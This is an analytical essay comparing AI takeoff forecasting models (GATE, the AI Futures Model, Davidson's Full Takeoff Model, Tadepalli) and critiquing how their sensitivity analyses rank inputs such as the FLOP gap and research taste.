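Epoch says in *GATE* that the FLOP gap "primarily" governs the speed of automation. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts AGI 10.8 orders of magnitude away by default. The gap is a fraction of that distance, 5.9 orders of magnitude by default. The first 10% of tasks are already automated and the other 90% are spread evenly over the gap, so each order of magnitude automates another 15% of tasks. With the lowest training requirement and the lowest fraction, the gap is only 2.9 orders of magnitude and each one automates 31%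 of tasks. With the highest values, the gap is 12.2 orders of magnitude and each one automates 7%.

GATE's default gap is wider than Davidson's, partly because it starts at 10% automation. Between 20% and 100%, it is still wider, at 5.3 orders of magnitude to his four. GATE also sets the gap as a fraction of the remaining distance, which avoids the contradictory combinations that Davidson had to redraw.

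Some combinations of GATE's inputs contradict the evidence. By default, giving AI more time to think is equivalent to up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of extra training, but this benefit can be anywhere from 0.75 to 7 orders of magnitude across the ranges of the two inputs involved. At 7, with the other inputs at their defaults, AI in the model could have automated 42% of tasks at the start of 2025, although running it on the harder ones would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Like the similar input in the Full Takeoff Model, this benefit mainly changes when automation happens, because it doesn't change the width of the gap.

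The FLOP gap determines how much automation each order of magnitude of effective compute brings, but the speed in years also depends on how fast effective compute grows. In GATE, that growth depends heavily on chips. Software can improve by at most four orders of magnitude by default, and its growth slows steadily as it approaches that limit. Extra thinking time covers 2.5 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude between the largest training run and AGI, so physical computation has to supply at least 4.3 of the remaining 8.3. Developers could get up to 2.3 by devoting all the compute available for AI to one training run for a year, but the rest has to come from more or better chips.

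The cost of those chips is very uncertain, even though the ranges in the table look narrow. If the planner wants to add as many chips in one year as the world already has, GATE's cost equation with the default inputs makes them ten times as expensive as they would be at a slower pace. The multiple is 2.3 at the favourable ends of the two ranges and 156 at the unfavourable ends. Epoch's emphasis on the FLOP gap may be right, but it is based on how the automation equation works rather than on a comparison with inputs like these.

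Research spending probably matters less. By default, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces only 0.44 doublings of software efficiency. This is far below most estimates of r because Epoch assumes that doubling the budget increases research labour by only about 27%. An optional setting cuts research spending by a factor of 2 to 20 to account for companies not capturing all the benefits of their research, but even a 20-fold cut would initially slow software progress by only about a third. The return of 0.44 could be anywhere from 0.06 to 10 if both of its inputs can take any value in their ranges.

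GATE can also model the planner's uncertainty, rather than the modellers', about how far automation will go. The planner starts with several theories that agree at first, but all except one predict that automation will stop before AI can do every task. Each time AI passes a predicted stopping point, the planner rules out the theory that predicted it and invests with more confidence. Doubt therefore tends to delay investment, though Epoch doesn't estimate by how much. Full automation is always possible in the end, so this option can't show what happens if AI stops improving.

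### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with the forecasts behind it. Its takeoff forecast listed milestones from AI that outperforms the best programmers to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would take without AI's help and how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made research 20 times faster. The forecasters held compute fixed after the first milestone. In their central case, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, as happens when r is about 2.

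In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model*, which covers both timelines and takeoff and puts full automation of coding about three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding. The speed-up is smaller partly because the new model includes diminishing returns to software research, which the old equations left out. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year, counting experimental compute as an input to research adds another, and updated estimates of other inputs account for the rest.

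The new model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a leading company's coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI software research and choose experiments as well as the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Its main milestone is superintelligence, which the developers define as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

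The AI Futures Model's main measure of takeoff is the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. This period starts earlier than Davidson and Houlden's, because people still choose most of the experiments when it begins. It ends at a level of general ability that the developers infer from AI's research ability, using a conversion they describe as very rough.

### What determines when takeoff starts

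The developers published what they call a basic sensitivity analysis, and say that the five main sliders on the model's website control the inputs with the most influence on timelines and takeoff. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the analysis in comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Three inputs have the most effect on when an Automated Coder arrives:

- the current doubling time of AI's time horizon on coding tasks;
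- how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last;
- the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

The model uses these, instead of comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

A calculation shows why the second input has such a large effect. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks, the next doubling takes six months, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. The table shows how many years it takes to reach a horizon of 3 or 125 years of work, two values that came up in the discussion of the model. A factor of 0.9 means each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The calculation leaves out any change in the speed of research.

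| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a 3-year horizon | Years to a 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 1.05 | 8.4 | 14.0 |

Changing the factor from 0.90 to 1.05 adds almost ten years if the Automated Coder requires a 125-year horizon, but fewer than five if it requires a 3-year one. At a factor of 0.90, the required horizon hardly matters because growth becomes so fast that the horizon soon passes both levels. The required horizon's rank in a one-at-a-time analysis would therefore depend heavily on the central value of the factor.

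METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this factor can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the full model. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because it isn't clear what a time horizon of several years means. For example, an AI might complete a three-year project only with regular feedback from a manager. METR suggests that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range of dates much more.

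Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, prefers the accelerating trend because he expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length. A horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. With his other settings unchanged, a constant doubling time delays the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. But if he also shortens the doubling time to about four months, the pace he associates with recent models, it arrives in 2030.

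These inputs also affect how long takeoff lasts. Kwa found that changing the factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to over four. One of the developers suspected that this was only because takeoff started later, when compute was growing more slowly. To check, the developer delayed the Automated Coder in different ways:

| Change to the inputs | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
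| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest required horizon and a factor of 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |

Takeoff takes almost the same time in all three cases, so the starting date seems to matter more than the reason for it. But the test doesn't fully isolate the growth of compute. If an Automated Coder requires more effective compute, AI also automates coding more gradually, and the developer acknowledged that this could affect takeoff too.

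### Why research taste matters so much

Once takeoff has started, the most influential input is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with twice as much taste gets twice as much value from the same experiments. In the model,

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

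Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and compute. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87 by default, so compute eventually limits the gains from better coding. The model's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2-fold to 201-fold. Compute doesn't limit the gains from better research taste in this way, because taste multiplies throughput rather than being an input to it, but the model sets a separate limit on taste far above the human range.

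Davidson and Houlden's model treats better AI as a larger number of parallel workers, so a shortage of experimental compute limits more capable AI just as it limits more numerous AI. The AI Futures Model separates research taste from labour, which lets AI speed up research on a fixed stock of chips even when compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other. This is why taste, which earlier models didn't include, can rank first among the inputs that drive its results.

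The AI Futures Model assumes that researchers at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI gains a constant number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. In the median case, each doubling raises AI's taste by 0.248 doublings, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

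At that rate, going from the median researcher's taste to the 99.9th percentile takes 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Surpassing the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median takes another 4.6. If taste improved twice as fast, both distances would halve, and research would also speed up more along the way. The taste input therefore affects both distance and speed, whereas most inputs in these models mainly affect one or the other.

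The feedback loop can also accelerate without extra compute or better coding, which the developers call a taste-only singularity. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Here m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is the same formula as for returns to software research, with m/β in place of r. The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The equivalent r is 0.79. Taste would only have to improve 27% faster, by about 0.5 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute instead of 0.4, for the loop to start accelerating.

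Because the median case is so close to the threshold, the simulations split between the two outcomes. Doublings get shorter in 38% of them, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. The developers attribute most of the difference from that forecast to their lower estimate of how fast taste improves, which they based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

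Kwa questioned whether the relationship holds far above that range. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and no such researcher is known to have existed. The developers have survey answers from 12 people that roughly support a constant gain per standard deviation between the median and the top researchers. But by the calculation above, about two-thirds of the distance AI has to cover lies beyond the top human researcher.

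Kwa also wondered whether coding and taste are separate skills or two ends of a range from small tasks to large ones. METR's simpler model doesn't separate them, and METR presents it as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff. If AI's taste followed directly from its ability to do longer tasks, the time-horizon inputs would matter more for takeoff and the separate taste input would matter less.

According to Kwa's notes on the sensitivity analysis, several other inputs could also lengthen takeoff to more than 6.5 years:

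- how far general ability must improve beyond the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher before AI outperforms top experts at almost everything;
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024;
- how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's;
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experimental compute;
- how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research;
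- how good an Automated Coder's taste already is.

According to Kwa, the parameter for the effect of unlimited coding labour looks influential mostly because its range is so wide. The Automated Coder's taste matters because it sets the starting point, so better taste leaves less distance to cover. Improvements in taste have little effect until AI overtakes a substantial number of researchers, because a company in the model uses AI's taste only in place of researchers whose taste is worse.

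### How long takeoff lasts

Eli Lifland, another of the developers, published both the model's results with his settings and his own estimates for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence:

| Duration | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

One year is therefore the model's 26th percentile, and three years is its 43rd. The medians are from Kwa's summary, which also gives Kokotajlo's own median as 1.5 years. The model's 50th percentile is two years higher than its 43rd, so the distribution is very wide above the middle.

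Takeoff can still be fairly fast when the taste loop doesn't accelerate on its own, because the company's compute keeps growing and coding continues to improve. This makes the results less polarised than those of the AI 2027 forecast, in which compute was fixed and takeoff tended to be either very fast or very slow. Starting from a superhuman coder instead of an Automated Coder, the new model gives a 38% probability that takeoff is at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. (It is a coincidence that this matches the probability of a taste-only singularity.)

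In the AI Futures Model, early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop stronger than the AI 2027 forecast's, about twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the developers correlated the inputs for coding with those for taste, and partly because some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after coding is fully automated. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, narrowing the FLOP gap on its own made takeoff faster but later. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early takeoffs should be the faster ones, because a late takeoff would begin with far more chips.

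In January 2026, the developers corrected an error in their comparison with AI 2027. The correction made the new model's superhuman coder arrive slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower. It didn't change the main finding that takeoff is slower than in AI 2027.

### What each model leaves fixed

Each model calculates several things that the other assumes or leaves out:

| | GATE | AI Futures Model |
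| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in compute | the planner chooses how much to invest | follows a preset path |
| How compute is divided between uses | the planner chooses | fixed shares |
| Chip research | responds to spending | no speed-up from AI |
| Research labour | part of a single research budget | people and AI, with coding and taste separate |
| Compute for experiments | not a separate input | limits research |
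| Compute needed for the main automation milestone | an input based on the brain | estimated from time horizons |
| Progress after full automation | more AI workers, but no further gain in what each can do | continues beyond superintelligence |

GATE can't show the effect of research taste, because a dollar of research spending buys the same input no matter who or what does the research. It also stops counting new abilities once AI can do every human task. The AI Futures Model sets the path of compute in advance, so expensive chips can't reduce investment and early profits from AI can't increase it. Neither model treats a shortage of training data as a separate constraint, so neither shows how data would rank against the other inputs.

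Lifland's adjustments roughly show how much the fixed hardware path matters. He raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, largely because AI might speed up chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year by only four percentage points, because new hardware takes longer than new software to have an effect.

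## How far do the rankings depend on the modellers' choices?

In the earlier two-input example, the gap ranged from 2 to 8 orders of magnitude and accounted for 80% of the variance in log duration. If we narrow that range to 3 to 6, which spans one doubling instead of two, the gap's share falls to 50%, even though the equation and the growth rate's range stay the same.

The original 80% share of variance came entirely from the input ranges. Doubling the gap doubles the crossing time and doubling the growth rate halves it, so the crossing time is equally sensitive to both. An input's share of variance therefore reflects the modeller's uncertainty about it as well as how the model works. Learning more about an input lowers its share, even though takeoff depends on it as much as before.

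### Disputed ranges

Modellers choose many of these ranges by judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

Davidson's range for the gap, one to eight orders of magnitude, spans three doublings, so the gap would account for 90% of the variance in the two-input example. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests raising the minimum to about four orders of magnitude, based on a comparison of easy and hard language benchmarks. With Davidson's maximum of eight, that leaves one doubling, so the gap's share would fall to 50%, even though crossing the gap would typically take longer.

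The reviewer also gives a reason to raise the top of the range. Tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error may need four orders of magnitude more compute than language tasks, in addition to the differences within each group. This could put the gap above eight orders of magnitude. A range from 4 to 12 would bring the gap's share back up to 72%.

Tadepalli's leading input depends on a similar choice. The range for growth in research input is 0.64 to 1.15 a year. Tadepalli set the lower end without a separate source, by placing it as far below the baseline, on a logarithmic scale, as the upper end is above it. By a rough calculation from these distributions, efficiency progress accounts for 85% of the variance in log efficiency returns.

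Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have a growth rate of 0.21. If the range extended down to that figure, research input growth would account for about 60% and efficiency progress for only 40%. Excluding the figure could be justified because many people in the sector don't work on leading models, but Tadepalli's advice that efficiency progress is the most important thing to measure depends on excluding it.

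Ranges also go out of date. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a later revision of Davidson's inputs, has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year (a continuous rate of 2.48), compared with about 2.5-fold (0.92) in the original. At a constant rate, the faster growth would cut the time to cross four orders of magnitude from ten years to less than four. If the range for growth in the two-input example extended to 2.48, the gap's share would fall from 80% to about 55%.

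### Independent or correlated inputs

The published range of durations comes from Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model, in which a high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap. His ranking instead varies each input alone, so it shows the effect of the training requirement with the gap held at its central value. A modeller could reasonably want either result, but the ranking doesn't show how much each input contributed to the published range.

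Two of Tadepalli's six inputs, the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software and the rate of efficiency progress, aren't quite independent. Tadepalli drew all six independently on the grounds that their data sources are unrelated, but the software share is calculated from the rate of algorithmic progress. If we substitute the rate from the study of language model training, which is also one of the four sources for efficiency progress, the software share falls from 0.46 to 0.40. Faster algorithmic progress should therefore raise both inputs, and with them both kinds of returns.

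A correlation between efficiency returns and capability returns would make little difference to the headline result, which is that both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. If those two figures stay the same, both must exceed 1 in between 41% and 56% of draws, whatever the correlation. A correlation would make the variance shares harder to interpret, though, because learning the value of one input would also give information about the other.

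### Runs that don't finish by 2100

Davidson's percentiles for dates include the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation before 2100, but his percentiles for durations leave them out.

The missing runs are late, and at least some of them are slow. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, 90% of runs reach 20% automation by early 2088, but only 89% finish before 2100. So in at least about one run in a hundred, takeoff had already lasted nearly 12 years when the simulation ended, while in others it may not have started.

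Excluding the unfinished runs could shift the slow end of the distribution much more than the median. If every excluded run had a slower takeoff than every run that finished, the median would rise from 2.9 to about 3.5 years, and the 80th percentile from 7.6 to about 12 years. The 90th percentile would fall among the unfinished runs, so its value would be unknown. The true figures are probably between the reported ones and these.

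Conditioning on an early enough finish can also create correlations between inputs. Suppose that in the two-input example we discard the slowest 11% of crossings, those that take more than 16.6 years. Samples with a wide gap are then kept only if growth is fast enough, so the gap and the growth rate, which were independent, now have a correlation of about 0.19. The variance of log duration falls by about a quarter, but the gap's first-order index falls only from 80% to 76%. In this case, conditioning affects the range of results more than the ranking.

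The effect on Davidson's ranking could be larger, because his distribution for the training requirement includes some extremely high values. Runs with those values are the least likely to finish by 2100. Leaving out those runs narrows the effective range of the input he ranks first.

### A duration, a date or a yes-or-no answer

The same simulation can produce different rankings depending on which output is analysed. The table uses the original ranges from the two-input example and changes only the output.

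| Output | Gap | Growth rate | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of the duration | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Duration in years | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| Does the crossing take less than ten years? | 66% | 8% | 25% |
| Does the crossing take less than five years? | 34% | 12% | 54% |

Crossing the gap in less than five years requires both a narrow gap and fast growth, so neither input explains much on its own. Tadepalli's indices are similarly limited because they divide up the variance of a single yes-or-no result, and the division could be different for a question about how fast progress accelerates.

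The ranking in the Full Takeoff Model also depends on the question being asked. In the second Monte Carlo run, lowering the training requirement shortened takeoff much less in AI research than in the economy. The requirement ranks first for takeoff speed in the Open Philanthropy summary, but it might not have if Davidson had used the research measure as his headline measure.

Criticism of the predicted dates for AGI doesn't necessarily apply to the predicted length of takeoff. Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report, published with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for longer median timelines. Some reasons to expect AGI later also imply a faster takeoff. For example, if the training requirement is held fixed, a narrower gap delays AGI and shortens takeoff.

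Labels can also obscure the difference between fast and slow takeoff. *Monte Carlo analysis* classes most runs as a "slow takeoff", while *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the same forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but very steep.

### One input at a time when inputs interact

The last row of the table also shows how one-at-a-time analysis can fail. With both inputs at their central values, the crossing takes 9.2 years. Raising only the growth rate, to its maximum of 1.4, shortens it to 6.6 years. An analyst who varied one input at a time would therefore conclude that growth has no effect on whether the crossing takes more than five years.

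But if the gap is only 2 orders of magnitude, crossing it takes 4.6 years at a growth rate of 1.0 and 6.6 years at 0.7, so the growth rate has the most influence on the crossing time, with a total-order index of 66%.

The training requirement and the gap also interact in Davidson's simulation, because a low requirement rules out a wide gap. When the Monte Carlo analysis draws a low requirement with a wide gap, it draws again. A one-at-a-time analysis holds the gap at four orders of magnitude, so when it sets the training requirement low enough, it tests a combination that Davidson ruled out.

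### Inputs that the equations leave out

An input that isn't in a model's equations accounts for none of the variance in its results, however important it is in reality. The Full Takeoff Model has no term for training data or for the simulated environments in which AI practises tasks. Davidson acknowledges this in the Open Philanthropy summary, and thinks takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if good data takes a long time to produce, and faster if it doesn't.

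He also suggests that a fuller model could include data by using a combined gap, which developers could cross with either more compute or better data. Rising investment and automation would help supply both. But high-quality data, unlike chips and algorithms, wasn't already doubling every one to three years, so developers might cross the data part of the gap more slowly.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computational experiments, but the published Full Takeoff Model includes them. Software research needs physical compute for experiments, much as other work needs machinery, and a shortage of it can slow progress. Davidson doesn't list the strength of this bottleneck among his seven leading inputs or state in his summary how many years it adds.

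The reviewer of the draft had agreed that modelling experiments could be important, and said the same about the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which ranks fifth in the published analysis. A sensitivity analysis of the draft would also have found that the seventh input, trading training for thinking time, had no influence, because Davidson had switched it off.

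Davidson also assumes that spending rises faster once investors recognize AI's potential, instead of calculating how much companies would profit from spending more. In an online discussion of the report, he called this a significant weakness. For instance, companies might not capture enough of the value they create to raise money for training runs much larger than $5 billion. The ranking can't show how much that possibility matters.

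### Do wide ranges allow for a wrong equation?

A commenter in the same discussion argued that the semi-endogenous growth models Davidson uses have little empirical support and should count as weak evidence. In these models, technology gets harder to improve as it advances, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain progress.

Davidson replied that he knows of no better way to predict how research spending turns into progress. Extrapolating past progress would be simpler, but it would underestimate future progress if investment or automation made research effort grow faster than before. He thinks semi-endogenous models fit the data better than the alternatives. He also put wide bounds on the returns to research in the Monte Carlo analysis, in case the historical relationship doesn't hold in future.

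That is a reasonable defence against the charge of overconfidence, but the bounds are lopsided. Davidson's range for returns to software research runs from 0.64 to 4 times the central value. It allows for research becoming much more productive than the historical estimate implies, but not much less.

Wide bounds also allow only for different values in the same equation, not for returns that collapse halfway through takeoff or progress that depends on something other than research effort. A wider range makes an input more influential, so software returns may rank fourth in Davidson's analysis partly because their bounds are wide enough to allow for the unknown.

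The reviewer had a related worry about delays in putting AI to use. Whatever the values of the other inputs, growth in the equations can become infinite only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks to zero. The reviewer asked Davidson either to argue that delays would shrink to zero or to model them directly.

Davidson partly answers this in his summary. He doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because neither deals directly with customers, so they face fewer regulations and less public distrust. He also points out that delays could shorten takeoff if they hold back weaker AI more than stronger AI. Even the direction of the effect is therefore hard to guess from outside the model.

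Running the model more times can't show whether its equations are right, so the reviewer suggested three other tests. The first was to start the model in 2012 and check how well it predicts the next ten years. The second was to weight tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, to see whether this arbitrary choice affects the forecast. The third was to identify surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The reviewer wasn't enthusiastic about any of these tests, and the first is weakened because Davidson had partly fitted the inputs to that history.

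The reviewer's forecast depended on whether to trust the model's equations. If something like the model is correct, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson's, because the gap is probably wider than Davidson assumes. But the reviewer also saw a good chance of a faster and earlier takeoff, because new techniques could improve AI in ways the model can't represent. No input in the Monte Carlo analysis accounts for this doubt about the equations.

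### What a sound analysis should report

Andrea Saltelli, who has written much of the standard guidance on sensitivity analysis, led the 2017 review that counted one-at-a-time analyses across the sciences. He and his co-authors distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that cause the variation. Both should vary all the inputs together over their full ranges, unless the model is linear.

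Saltelli and Paola Annoni illustrated the reason with geometry. If each input's range is one side of a cube, every point in a one-at-a-time analysis lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With seven inputs, the number in Davidson's ranking, the ball fills less than 4% of the cube.

They also recommend choosing the index to suit the question. The first-order index shows which input is most worth measuring next, and the total-order index shows which inputs a modeller can safely fix at a single value. The output should be the quantity the decision depends on, and modellers should vary doubtful assumptions, including the choice of equation, along with the numbers.

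The published takeoff analyses compare with these standards as follows:

| Analysis | Varies all inputs together | Ranks inputs | Measures interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Takeoff Model | yes, with correlations | one at a time | no |
| Davidson and Houlden | yes | no | no |
| Tadepalli | yes, independently | first-order shares of variance | partly |
| GATE | no | no | no |
| AI Futures Model | yes, with some correlations | a basic analysis | a few combinations |

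Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis is a proper uncertainty analysis, but his ranking doesn't meet Saltelli's standard for a nonlinear model, and Epoch AI was right to call it superficial.

Tadepalli comes closest to the standard. Its aim is to find which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about an explosion, and the first-order index is the right measure for that. But it doesn't give a total-order index for each input, so readers can't tell whether the tail index or the elasticity, at 2% each, is safe to ignore. The sampling design comes from a 2010 paper by Saltelli and others on estimating the total-order index, so calculating the missing figures should take little extra work.

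Davidson and Houlden test two variants of their equations, which few of the other studies do. However, they fix the elasticity between research labour and experimental compute. This is justified only if the elasticity's total-order index is close to zero, and it almost certainly isn't.

The simplest improvement would be to repeat each ranking with a second set of ranges, such as a critic's. Neither Davidson nor Tadepalli reports doing this. It would also help to publish the effect of changing each input by the same proportion, because that doesn't depend on how wide the modeller's ranges are.
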